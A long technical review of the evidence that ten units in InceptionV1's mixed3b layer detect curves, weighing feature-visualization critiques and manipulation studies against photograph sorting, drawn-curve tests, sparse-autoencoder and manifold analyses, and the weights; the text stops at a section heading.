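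The pictures in these examples fail in two ways. In the altered InceptionV1, a unit's picture changed while its behaviour on photographs stayed the same. In the ResNet-50, units that behaved differently had the same picture. Geirhos and colleagues' written definition of unreliability describes the first failure and their mathematical definition describes the second, but their results include both, and either would lead a person to label a unit wrongly.

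Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, extended the work by changing visualizations without adding any parts to the network. In one ResNet-50, they gave the output unit for wolf spiders a visualization with a Dalmatian's eyes and fur pattern, while accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. By their overlap measure, about 72 of the unit's top 100 dataset examples were the same before and after, though a Dalmatian now ranked first. They recommend looking at dataset examples as a simple way to detect such manipulation.

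Dataset examples can mislead too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) changed which dataset examples most strongly activated the units in a layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, while reducing its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The synthetic images barely changed. One unit's visualization still suggested cats when most of its top photographs showed goldfish. The earliest layers were the hardest to alter, possibly because later layers depend on the basic information early units extract. This is mildly reassuring about units near the input, though a deliberate attack on a different network is only loosely relevant to mixed3b.

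A viewer who looked at both the synthetic images and the photographs would have noticed something wrong in the 2023 experiments, where the synthetic images exposed the change, and in Bareeva and colleagues' experiments, where the photographs did. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, then changed both kinds of image at once in AlexNet and ResNet-50, and accuracy again fell by less than one point.

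The researchers also tested circuits, which they found with a program that scores the filters leading into a unit by how much they matter to it and keeps the most important ones. At first, the circuits held up rather well. When the researchers cut one circuit down to about 30% of its weights, the unit's original visualization reappeared. They then aimed a second kind of alteration at the circuits, which changed the filters the program selected but left the unit at the end behaving much as before. Both the original and the altered circuit looked like plausible accounts of the unit. This alteration worked less well when they targeted several circuits at once.

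It is unclear how much this counts against the curve circuits. The altered network has different weights, so part of the change in a circuit may accurately reflect that difference. The circuits group also read the curve detectors' weights directly rather than relying on a program's scores.

### From what can happen to what does happen

An altered network proves that a visualization can fail to show what a unit responds to in photographs, but it doesn't show how often this happens in unaltered networks. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and describe the altered networks mainly as motivation for the check on an ordinary one.

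A defender of the circuits work can reasonably object to drawing conclusions about the curve detectors from the altered networks alone, since making those networks produce misleading pictures took deliberate effort and InceptionV1's training had no such goal. But a mismatch could also arise without anyone intending it. Training adjusts the weights according to how the network handles photographs and doesn't reward accurate pictures, so the network's behaviour on synthetic images is a by-product. The check on last-layer units suggests that something of the kind does happen.

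Ordinary training also produces polysemantic units, which respond to several different things, and these can lead to a milder version of the same problem. If the optimizer finds only one of those things, a viewer will label the unit as if it responded to nothing else. Asking for several varied images helps only when the optimizer finds the others. One extreme image can therefore leave out a good part of a unit's behaviour even in a network that has not been altered.

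### What the highest point of a function reveals

The theorems generalize this point. A unit is a function f that takes an image x and returns an activation f(x). Geirhos and colleagues scale pixel values and activations to lie between 0 and 1. An InceptionV1 input contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so f has that many variables. A feature visualization is an attempt to find the input that maximizes f.

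The theorems assume that feature visualization succeeds perfectly and that the viewer has more information than it usually provides: the input x_max at which f is highest, the input x_min at which it is lowest, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. They concern how well the viewer can then predict f(x) for every other input. A decoder, D, is any rule for making these predictions, such as a formula, a program or a person's judgement. Its error is the largest difference between its prediction and f(x) over all possible inputs.

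Proposition 1 is a modest guarantee. There is a decoder whose error is never more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The rule predicts the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every input, without using the images. No activation can be further than half the range from the midpoint, so the rule's error can't exceed that.

Theorem 1 shows that, in the worst case, no decoder improves on this. For any decoder D and any function f in a certain class, the class contains a function f′ with the same x_max, x_min, f_max and f_min for which D's error is at least (f′_max − f′_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved this for the class of all functions, for functions that a neural network can compute, and for networks that minimize their average error on some set of data. It also holds for piecewise linear functions and for functions that only rise or only fall.

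Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the viewer only has to predict whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Even so, for any decoder and any non-constant f, there is an f′ in the same class, with the same four pieces of information, for which the decoder gives the wrong answer on at least one input.

A one-dimensional example contains most of the proof. Let x be a single number between 0 and 1 that describes how much an edge bends, from a straight line at 0 to a perfect curve at 1. Consider two units:

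f₁(x) = 0 up to x = 0.5, then 2x − 1

f₂(x) = 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units can produce the same report, with the lowest activation (0) for a straight line and the highest (1) for a perfect curve. But f₁ ignores a half-bent edge (x = 0.5), while f₂ responds to it fully. The viewer cannot tell the units apart, so they must make the same prediction for both. Predicting 0 is wrong by 1 for f₂, and predicting 1 is wrong by 1 for f₁. Predicting 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error and the result of applying Theorem 1 to this pair. If the viewer only has to decide whether the half-bent edge's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum, either answer is wrong for one of the units, as in Theorem 2.

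(There is a small wrinkle, because f₂ is at its highest everywhere from 0.5 to 1, so an optimizer might return a different point. Tilting the flat stretches very slightly makes the highest and lowest points unique, and the units still differ by almost 1 in the middle.)

Both units could in a sense be labelled "curve detector", but f₁ is selective for curves, while f₂ fires for almost anything with a bend in it. The dispute about the curve detectors is partly about which of these units they resemble, and a picture of the perfect curve can't show which.

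Extra knowledge about the function can make prediction possible. If we knew that the activation never changes faster than x itself, the only way for f to climb from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 would be the straight line f(x) = x, so the two end points would determine the whole function. Mathematicians call such a limit on steepness a Lipschitz constant, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that a small enough one helps. Most of the other assumptions they tried don't help enough. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error shrinks from half the range to no less than a quarter. They proved that exact prediction is always possible only for constant functions and for straight lines in one dimension, which are far simpler than a unit that takes 150,528 inputs.

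They also looked for this effect in real units. If simpler functions are easier to read, people should do better on units where the optimizer follows a straighter path. They tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units from the 2023 human study and found that units whose path turned less sharply in the first few steps had higher human scores (correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). A different measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). They call this evidence very preliminary, which seems right.

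### Worst cases and known weights

The worst-case theorem guarantees that each function has a troublesome counterpart with the same extremes. It doesn't imply that training often produces such counterparts, or that a viewer's prediction is wrong for any particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which networks could easily learn in training, but they leave open how often this happens. Answering that would require a theory of which functions training tends to produce, and nobody has one.

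The experiments with people offer a partial answer. Participants who saw feature visualizations beat chance, which Geirhos and colleagues say is consistent with Theorem 2 because a viewer's guesses may suit some functions and not others. They add that a viewer who does better than chance on one function does worse on another. But that trade-off applies over the whole class of possible functions, and trained units are a tiny and probably unusual part of it. Since people beat chance on average over randomly chosen units, training seems to favour units that match human guesses, at least at the extremes. With less extreme photographs, people who saw feature visualizations did little better than chance. This fits the worry behind the theorem better, because f₁ and f₂ also agree at the extremes and differ in between.

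The theorems also have little relevance to someone who knows the weights. The class of "neural networks" in Theorem 1 represents a viewer who knows only that f is a neural network. That viewer can't rule out f′, which is also a network but has different weights. A researcher who has the weights of f can rule it out by computing f(x) at the point where the two differ.

In practice, anyone who makes a feature visualization can also run the unit on any image, because the optimizer needs the gradient of the unit's activation at every step, and whoever can compute that gradient can run the unit. The circuits researchers had every weight in InceptionV1 and could measure the unit's response to as many photographs or drawings as they wanted.

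This limits the theorems' reach, but they still matter because people make visualizations to understand thousands of weights they can't take in at a glance. The theorems show that a visualization discards the information needed to predict how the unit responds to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues note that the same is true of a handful of top dataset examples, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. Evidence from the middle of the unit's range, such as its response to a half-bent edge, supplies the missing information.

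### Does optimization reveal causes?

The circuits group argues that a visualization establishes a causal link, and this is correct about the image as a whole. But a label such as "curve detector" is meant to describe how a unit responds to other images too, particularly photographs. The visualization supports that label only if whatever drives the unit in the synthetic image also drives it in photographs.

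One of the altered networks shows that the premise can be false. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a donut as its visualization. The donut image does activate the unit, so the causal link is real, but the unit does not respond to donuts in photographs. Someone who inferred the unit's label from that link would wrongly call it a donut detector.

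Nothing suggests that 3b:379 is like this. The example shows only that the argument needs evidence other than the visualization, and the check on last-layer units suggests that such evidence isn't always found in ordinary networks. If a cat visualization's activations in the early and middle layers are no closer to a cat photograph's than an aeroplane photograph's are, the visualization may be activating the "cat" unit by a route that photographs seldom use.

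Another, smaller problem is that visualizations contain colours, textures and background patterns as well as shapes, and optimizing the whole image doesn't reveal how much each contributes to the response. To say that the curve causes the response, a researcher has to know that the unit would fire less without it. They can test this by changing one thing at a time, as the circuits group did with drawn curves.

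Dataset examples have the opposite weakness, since they are the right kind of image but don't isolate the cause. The two kinds of image therefore partly complement each other. If both show curves, the synthetic image makes it less likely that curves merely accompany the real cause, and the dataset examples make it less likely that the optimizer has found something irrelevant.

### Exploring and confirming

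On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues repeat their advice to use feature visualization for exploration, not confirmation. In the paper, they warn that even combining it with dataset examples, as they recommend, may not be reliable, because people can manipulate dataset examples too.

Their claim that visualizations don't explain how networks process photographs goes further than the evidence supports. They tested ten categories, one layer of visualized units and one network, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The recommendation needs much less evidence. A researcher who accepts only that a picture can mislead, and that nobody can tell from the picture alone when it does, already has reason to test a label some other way.

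They also ask anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the check on it. Görgün and colleagues, for instance, use statistics from real images to guide the optimizer, and report that the resulting pictures are easier for people to understand. The network might well process these pictures more like photographs too, but this needs to be measured separately, because a picture can become clearer to people without the network processing it more like a photograph.

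Under the recommendation, the first of the seven arguments for the curve detectors supplies a hypothesis to test. The visualizations gave researchers good reason to suspect that ten units in mixed3b detect curves, and the researchers used them to decide which stimuli to draw. Whether the units do detect curves has to be judged from their responses to those stimuli.

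## How the curve units respond to photographs and drawn curves

The circuits group's best answer to the criticism is that several kinds of evidence support the curve detectors and that they agree. No member of the group seems to have made this reply directly, so readers have to put it together from the original articles, most of which are older than the criticism. The nearest thing to an exchange is in the acknowledgements of the critics' paper, where Geirhos and colleagues thank Chris Olah, first author of the article that opened the circuits series, for discussion and feedback, and add that he doesn't necessarily share their opinions.

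In its 2020 article on the ten units, the group wrote that artificial networks are unusually easy to study because researchers can read and change every weight, optimize images and record activations across a whole dataset. Each method gives a different view of a unit, and the group wrote, "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big."

Agreement between the methods is good evidence if they can go wrong independently. If they all depend on the same visualization, they could agree and still be wrong. So it matters both what each test found and whether a misleading visualization could have produced the same result.

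Most of the detailed results are about 3b:379, because some of the tests took a lot of manual work. The group thought the same ideas would apply to the other nine units.

### Photographs at every level of activation

The group first ran 3b:379 on ImageNet photographs and looked at the full range of its activations. It used the values before ReLU, which show how close the unit came to firing when it stayed silent. These values averaged about −200, and the unit fired on about 11% of photograph crops, each the size of the area that feeds the unit at a single position. Above zero, the number of crops fell roughly exponentially, with each equal step up in activation dividing the number of remaining crops by about the same factor.

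The researchers then took random photographs from each level of activation and laid them out in order:

- The strongest activations came from curves much like the one in the unit's feature visualization.
- Weak positive activations came from flawed curves, which were too flat, tilted the wrong way or otherwise imperfect.
- Activations near zero mostly came from straight lines or images with no arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off.
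- The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees off.

The bottom of the list is probably the most informative part, because if 3b:379 simply responded to round objects, there would be no obvious reason for curves that face the wrong way to inhibit it more than a blank wall does.

But the group pointed out that many of the photographs that most strongly excite 3b:379 show clocks, so a viewer might well conclude that it detects clocks.

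### Sorting 800 photographs by hand

To make the comparison less impressionistic, Nick Cammarata, the article's first author, sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of random photographs from each band of 100 units of activation. With a plain random sample, nearly all the photographs would have been ones that the unit ignores. He used four groups:

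1. Curve: the image has a curve across most of its width, at an orientation similar to the one in the feature visualization.
2. Imperfect curve: there is a similar curve with at least one serious defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc.
3. Unrelated: there is no curve.
4. Opposing curve: there is a curve more than 45 degrees away from the one in the visualization.

The groups separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the top and opposing curves at the bottom.

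I think it is fairer to call the test partly dependent on the visualization than circular. The definitions of three groups refer to the visualization, but it could still have failed the test.

In Geirhos and colleagues' altered network, for example, the donut picture belongs to a unit that responds to feathers in photographs. Someone who sorted photographs by their resemblance to that picture would have found that donuts did not excite the unit. For 3b:379, the picture supplied the categories, and the unit's responses to photographs showed whether those categories fitted.

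A bigger worry is that one person, Cammarata, did all the sorting. He didn't know the activations, but he knew the hypothesis, and there is no second set of labels to show how often another person would have disagreed.

Unit 3b:379 also fired for many photographs that Cammarata had not put in either curve group. The researchers examined these with attribution pictures, which show what the previous layer, mixed3a, contributed to the response, and many of the pictures contained subtle curves. Cammarata had found faint curves hard to judge, partly because looking at hundreds of curves gave him afterimages that he couldn't tell from real curves. The researchers concluded that the unit seemed to be "a superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

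The faint curve in the photograph might be what activates the units, but the attribution pictures used to show this are the weakest step in the analysis of the photographs. They are themselves feature visualizations, so they share that method's problems. They may also be biased towards curves. Mixed3a has its own curve detectors, which feed the ones in mixed3b, and an image optimized to excite those units will probably contain curves even if something else in the photograph activated them. Erasing the faint curve and measuring how far the activation drops would be a cleaner check, because it doesn't involve an optimizer.

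### How much of the activation comes from curves

The groups separate cleanly on a plot that gives equal space to every level of activation, although strong activations are very rare. When the researchers weighted the labels by how often each level occurs in ImageNet, the strong activations were too rare to see on the plot, and most of the photographs that Cammarata had classed as curves turned out to come from levels at which the unit fires weakly or not at all.

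The group responded by measuring how much each level contributes to the unit's expected activation, its average output over all cases. If p(a) is the share of cases with activation a, the expected activation is

E = Σ a · p(a)

and each level contributes a · p(a) to the sum. If c(a) is the fraction of photographs at that level that a person labels as curves, the share of the expected activation that comes from curves is

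C = Σ a · p(a) · c(a) / E

The reason for multiplying by a is that the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so a larger activation has a larger effect on the rest of the network. Here is an invented unit that fires for 110 of 1,000 crops:

| Activation | Crops | Labelled as curves | Total activation | Activation from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 80 | 16 | 4,000 | 800 |
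| 200 | 25 | 15 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 600 | 5 | 5 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Only 36 of the 110 crops (33%) that make this unit fire contain curves, but those 36 account for 57% of its total activation (6,800 of 12,000).

The group found that curves and imperfect curves together supply 55% of 3b:379's total activation. It called this measure conservative because strong activations may matter even more than their size suggests. Max-pooling layers, for instance, pass on only the highest activation in each neighbourhood.

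The other 45% of the unit's activation comes from photographs that Cammarata, judging by eye, did not class as curves of the right orientation. The group attributed it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. Both explanations are plausible, but the main evidence for labelling errors is the attribution pictures. A sceptic who discounts those pictures can accept that curves are the largest single source of the unit's activation and still say that nearly half of it is unexplained. This matters most for the purity claim, that the unit has no meaningful secondary function. The hand sorting rules out a common second function with an obvious theme, because Cammarata would have noticed it, but it can't rule out a mix of weak ones.

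The group also explained why it didn't publish a precision-recall curve, the usual way to report how good a detector is. Precision is the share of firing cases that really contain a curve, and recall is the share of curves for which the unit fires. Recall would depend more on the labeller's error rate for images that hardly matter than on the unit itself. Suppose the labeller of the invented unit above also mistakenly marks 4% of the 890 silent crops as curves. Those 36 crops would count as curves the unit missed, and recall would drop from 100% to 50%. If he mismarked only 1% of them, recall would be 80%.

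This is a good reason to leave out recall, but it means that the photographs can't show how many curves 3b:379 misses. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes from Anthropic, where Olah now works, reports that a feature's specificity (how likely the concept is to be present when the feature fires) has been easier to measure than its sensitivity (how likely the feature is to fire when the concept is present). For curves, an easier way to measure sensitivity is to draw them.

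### Rotating photographs

For the fourth of their seven arguments, Olah and colleagues rotated photographs that excite a curve detector and recorded the activations of the whole family of curve detectors. Each unit's activation formed a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped firing, another started.

This test does not use feature visualization. The researchers chose the photographs by activation, and rotating them is a simple operation on the pixels. Rotation also rules out some other explanations, because a rotated photograph keeps the same colours and much the same texture. If the unit's activation falls, the cause must be something with an orientation.

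A family of straight-edge detectors would produce a similar row of bumps, because straight edges have orientations too. Everything else in the photograph also rotates with the curve, so the units could be responding to the numerals or tick marks on a clock instead of its curved rim. The test is therefore strong evidence that the ten units respond to the same feature at different angles, but much weaker evidence that the feature is a curve.

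### Drawn curves

The group wrote a program that draws curves with a chosen orientation and radius. It chose these properties because the photographs suggested that the units were most sensitive to them. The group then recorded a unit's activation for each combination and plotted the results as a heat map of orientation against radius.

The best drawn curves raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and they had about the same orientation and curvature as the unit's feature visualization. A value that high would practically never occur in a normal distribution. It is less rare here because the unit's activations tail off more slowly, but a simple arc is clearly an unusually good stimulus for these units.

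On the heat map, the region of strong activation is roughly a triangle. Nearly straight curves excite the unit only within a narrow range of orientations, and the range widens as curves get tighter. The group's explanation is that a tightly bent curve passes through many directions, and a full circle through all of them, so it is more likely to include a segment in an orientation that excites the unit.

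The units respond to curves with a wide range of radii. The group also found that it made little difference whether the shapes were filled in or coloured, which agrees with what it had seen in the photographs. This is the most direct evidence for the generality claim, and the group considered it the most compelling.

But the tolerance for large radii raised another possibility. A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the units respond partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. Perhaps they respond to any shape with the right orientation, and the researchers had only drawn curves. The researchers couldn't draw every possible shape, so they tested this possibility with angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a corner.

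The heat map for angles has two separate stripes instead of a filled triangle. Along each stripe, one side of the angle lines up with a tangent of the unit's preferred curve (a straight line that just touches it). Activation is strongest where the stripes meet, because there the whole angle looks most like the preferred curve. In a series of drawn shapes that changed gradually from an angle into an arc, peak activation rose and the gap between the stripes filled in as the shapes became rounder.

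The rival explanation is therefore partly right, since a well-placed straight side does excite the unit. But an arc excites it more, and the activation grows steadily as the corner becomes rounder. The series from angle to arc includes the partly curved edges that a viewer would need to tell apart the two hypothetical units in the previous section.

### What drawings can and can't settle

Drawn curves don't depend on feature visualization, except that it may have suggested the idea. They also give the causal evidence that the group said its visualizations provided, because two drawings can differ only in orientation.

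The complaint that Geirhos and colleagues make about synthetic images could also be made about drawn curves, but it has less force there. InceptionV1 trained on photographs, and an arc on a plain background that drives a unit to 24 standard deviations puts the network into a state that photographs may rarely produce. But an optimizer adjusts 150,528 numbers using full information about what raises the unit's activation, so it can find patterns that excite the unit for reasons unrelated to photographs. The drawing program has only a few settings and uses no information about the unit. If a hypothesis that came from photographs predicts which drawings will excite the unit, the match is much less likely to be an accident. Using both kinds of image also helps, because the photographs are familiar to the network and the drawings lack their clutter.

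The triangles on the heat maps for the drawn curves have thin streaks, which the group called wisps, where a tiny change in orientation or curvature greatly changes the activation. Some changes that a person can barely see moved it by several standard deviations. The group accepted that the curve detectors are "fragile and non-robust", and found the same problem in much simpler units near the start of the network. It suspected that worse cases exist among all possible images, which can vary in far more than two properties.

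This suspicion helps the critics, because if small changes to a drawn arc can change a unit's response that much, an optimizer that is free to change every pixel has plenty to exploit. The wisps are also a problem for the generality claim, because they mean that the unit responds to a wide range of curves overall but might ignore a particular one for no visible reason. But they don't suggest that it detects something other than curves.

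The drawings also test only the alternatives that somebody thinks to draw. The feature visualizations of curve detectors contain small lines perpendicular to the curve, which the group called combing. It found combing in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. It considered several explanations and favoured none. The lines may simply accompany many real curves, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock's rim. They may help the units detect fur, or they may be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. If the fur explanation is right, the units have a modest second use, and the purity claim would need a qualification. The visualizations provided a useful lead here, because tests with only clean arcs would not have revealed combing.

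Unit 4a:406, in the next layer, shows how drawings alone can mislead. When tested with drawn curves, it looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. The dataset examples show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so the group thought of it as a detector for tilted circles. This is a decent argument for using both drawings and photographs, and a reason not to infer too much from a tidy tuning curve, even for the units in mixed3b.

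### Gaps in the family

The family claim is that the ten units together cover every orientation. The group plotted the units' responses on a radial tuning curve, where direction from the centre shows the orientation of the drawn curve and distance shows the unit's activation. Each unit appears as a petal, and if the family were complete, the petals would go all the way round.

The ten curve units don't quite cover every orientation. The group's own plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The group explained them partly by pointing to other units in the layer, which it called double curve detectors. These respond to curves at two different orientations and help fill the gaps, so the layer as a whole covers every orientation if they count. But this explanation raises a problem, because a unit that responds to two unrelated orientations is polysemantic, or at least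 appears to be.

Liv Gorton took up both problems in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, a paper for a 2024 workshop. In symbols, Gorton's sparse autoencoders approximate a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder for mixed3b had eight times as many features as there were units in the part of the layer it covered, so it had room to separate things that single units mix together. It learned from activations on ImageNet photographs and had no information about curves.

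Gorton repeated the circuits group's test, with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, on the features instead of the units. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps, where no unit did. One double curve detector, 3b:359, split mainly into three features, one for each of its two orientations and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones became stronger. This would be expected if the network represents two separate curves, because describing one curve can take two active features when there is a double feature, but takes only one when there are two clean single features.

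The agreement on the known detectors is encouraging, because the autoencoder's results could easily have shown that some combination of units responds to curves and that the individual units are arbitrary pieces of it. Gorton also corrected a popular copy of InceptionV1 in a newer programming library before using it. One kind of layer in the copy differed slightly from the original, which changed the model's behaviour significantly and could have spoiled the comparison.

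Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and gave examples instead of a systematic survey. The curve features have better support than the paper's other features, for which Gorton relied mainly on dataset examples and feature visualizations. The first autoencoders covered only one of the layer's branches, the 5 × 5 filters where the curve detectors are. In later experiments on all four branches together, curve features were among the most concentrated in that branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Part of what the layer represents about curves is therefore outside the branch that contains the ten units.

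### Ten units or one curve manifold

Gorton's result raises the question of how many curve detectors there are. Orientation varies continuously, so another detector could always fit between two existing ones. The possible orientations of a curve form a circle, because a 360-degree rotation brings the curve back to its starting orientation. A circle is a simple manifold, as mathematicians call a continuous space like this.

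Olah and a colleague, Josh Batson, took up the question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). A network could represent a curve's angle with a single unit, or with two units for its sine and cosine. InceptionV1 uses about ten units, each for its own range. To see why a network might do this, they built a toy problem with many features spaced evenly around a circle. Each example has a random angle θ and a strength m, and the feature at angle φ takes the value

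m · cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ|/ℓ ≤ π/2, and 0 otherwise

The number ℓ sets how finely the network has to distinguish angles. With ℓ = 1, a feature responds to anything within 90 degrees, and with ℓ = 1/4, only to anything within 22.5 degrees. They varied ℓ and found that the small network tended to break the circle into separate pieces, which they called emergent discretization. They described the results as extremely preliminary and thought the finest divisions might be a failure of training. But the toy problem offers one reason a network might use a family of separate units for something continuous.

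In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that it is better to represent a continuous property, such as a curve's angle, directly. They replace the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with small groups of directions, called blocks, and keep only the few most active blocks. Each block produces a vector whose length shows how strongly something is present and whose direction shows which version of it is present. In a block with two directions, the vector (3, 4) would mean a curve of strength 5 at an angle of about 53 degrees, and (6, 8) would mean a curve twice as strong at the same angle. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to use a different feature for each range of angles.

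They first tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. Their block methods recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each component, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They then repeated the drawn-curve test on InceptionV1 and found one block that stayed active for curves of every orientation. They interpret the original units and Gorton's features as fragments of a single curve manifold.

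Next they asked how the block represents the angle. As a drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's output traces a closed loop, which they wrote as a sum of waves:

m(θ) = Σ (a_ω · cos ωθ + b_ω · sin ωθ)

Here ω counts how many times the wave repeats in one full turn, and a_ω and b_ω are fixed directions. The wave with ω = 1 distinguishes all angles. The wave with ω = 2 has the same value when a curve is turned by 180 degrees, and the wave with ω = 3 has the same value when it is turned by 120 degrees. These three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation.

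A unit with a narrow preference could read from such a representation by adding cosines of several multiples of θ. A unit that used only cos θ would be positive for 90 degrees on either side of its preferred angle. The sum cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ is 3 at the preferred angle, about 1.4 at 30 degrees away, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 60 degrees. After ReLU, a unit that used this sum would fire almost only within 45 degrees of its preferred curve, which is roughly how 3b:379 behaves.

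The waves may also explain why the curve detectors in mixed3a, and some in the layer before it, respond weakly to curves facing 180 degrees from the preferred direction. The circuits group found these responses and called them echoes. The ten units in mixed3b don't have them. A unit that relied heavily on the ω = 2 wave would have echoes, and Fel and colleagues make a similar connection for families of curve units that repeat every 180 degrees.

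The new description differs less from the old one than the word "fragments" suggests. If ten units have overlapping tuning curves around the circle of orientations, their combined activations already trace a closed loop as a curve rotates. The loop therefore follows from the tuning curves that the circuits group published in 2020. The block in this experiment also had 16 dimensions, more than enough to hold the directions of all ten units, so it could cover every orientation even if the units had no deeper connection. But nothing in the training forced the method to put all the orientations into one block, so the fact that it did is some evidence that they belong together.

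Fel and colleagues note that enough waves can describe any shape, and they report that the pattern is far from a random baseline. The most informative comparison would be with ten separately tuned units, because they would also produce a few strong low-frequency waves. Fel and colleagues measured how compactly blocks describe a network's activations in a newer vision model, DINOv3, not in InceptionV1.

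In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah wrote that any such manifold can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional features, but that the continuous description is more natural when the points in between mean something. His example is that a network might represent midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. By that standard, curves fit the continuous description well, because a curve at 40 degrees is between one at 30 and one at 50. Goodfire, the company behind the block method, argues in *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* that no single sparse autoencoder feature can capture a whole curved manifold, but that a group of features can be enough to reconstruct it.

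The change mostly supports the purity claim. The manifold still represents curves, and neither Gorton nor Fel and colleagues found that any of the ten units also detects something unrelated. A unit's weaker response to neighbouring orientations doesn't count against the purity claim if the unit reads from something continuous. The 45% of activation that the hand sorting left unexplained is still unexplained, because both later tests used drawn curves rather than those photographs.

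The later work strengthens the claim that the curve units form a family, but makes it less likely that these ten are the complete set. Cammarata, who sorted the photographs in 2020, also co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*, so at least one member of the original group seems willing to redescribe the family this way.

The new description still includes the ten units. Each has its own ReLU, and the next layer's weights multiply their outputs one at a time. Whether the network uses the units as separate detectors or as samples from one continuous curve therefore depends on how the weights combine those outputs, and we can't determine this from the units' responses to photographs or drawings.

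## What the weights show about the curve units

The last three of the circuits group's seven arguments rely on the weights, which show how the network computes a curve unit's response and how later layers use it.

### From edges to curves

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarized how InceptionV1 builds a curve detector. Gabor filters near the pixels respond to an edge or stripe at one orientation. They feed units that detect rough lines, which feed line detectors and early curve detectors. Those two groups feed the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. At each step, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape that the later unit responds to most strongly.

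Olah and colleagues describe the last step, from the early curve detectors in mixed3a to the ten units, in the most detail. Each early detector connects to each of the ten units through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position in the filter. If the two units prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form the curve, surrounded by zeros or small negative weights. If they prefer opposing orientations, negative weights run along the curve. If the orientations are close but not equal, the positive weights are often larger towards the end of the curve that fits the early unit better.

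Take an invented unit that prefers arches, like the top of a circle. It has two inputs, an early arch unit and an early cup unit, which prefers the bottom of a circle. These are the weights from the arch unit:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
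| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights from the cup unit are −2 wherever this grid has a 2, and 0 elsewhere. The bias is −3.

Suppose an arch in the image runs through the five positions where the arch weight is 2. The early arch unit outputs 1 at the three positions in row 2 and 0.5 at the two in row 3, where the curve slopes away. The arch weights then contribute 3 × 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 8, and the bias of −3 brings the total to 5. For a cup whose lowest part lies on the same three positions in row 2, the cup weights contribute −6, and the total is −9. A straight edge along row 2 weakly activates both early units, say at 0.4, and their contributions cancel.

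| Image | From arch weights | From cup weights | Total with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch in the right place | 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Arch one row lower | −3 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Straight edge | 2.4 | −2.4 | −3 | 0 |
| Cup | 0 | −6 | −9 | 0 |

The totals for the arch, the edge and the cup fall in the same order as 3b:379's responses to photographs, which were most negative for opposing curves and intermediate for straight lines. The real unit also takes input from line detectors, which is probably why a well-placed straight edge can excite it a little.

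Turning the grid a quarter turn clockwise gives a detector for the right-hand side of a circle, with the 2s in column 4 (rows 2 to 4) and column 3 (rows 1 and 5). The inputs become early units that prefer the right-hand and left-hand sides of a circle. The real weights rotate in much the same way. Shah estimated that this kind of repetition reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

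But the published pictures of these weights show selected examples. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, showed four curve detectors at 90-degree intervals and noted that they had chosen units with clean weights and even spacing. They also warned that one unit in a family may be wired slightly differently from the rest. *Zoom In* reports the pattern for every pair of early and later curve detectors in similar orientations, and four examples are not enough to support that claim.

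### What the grids leave out

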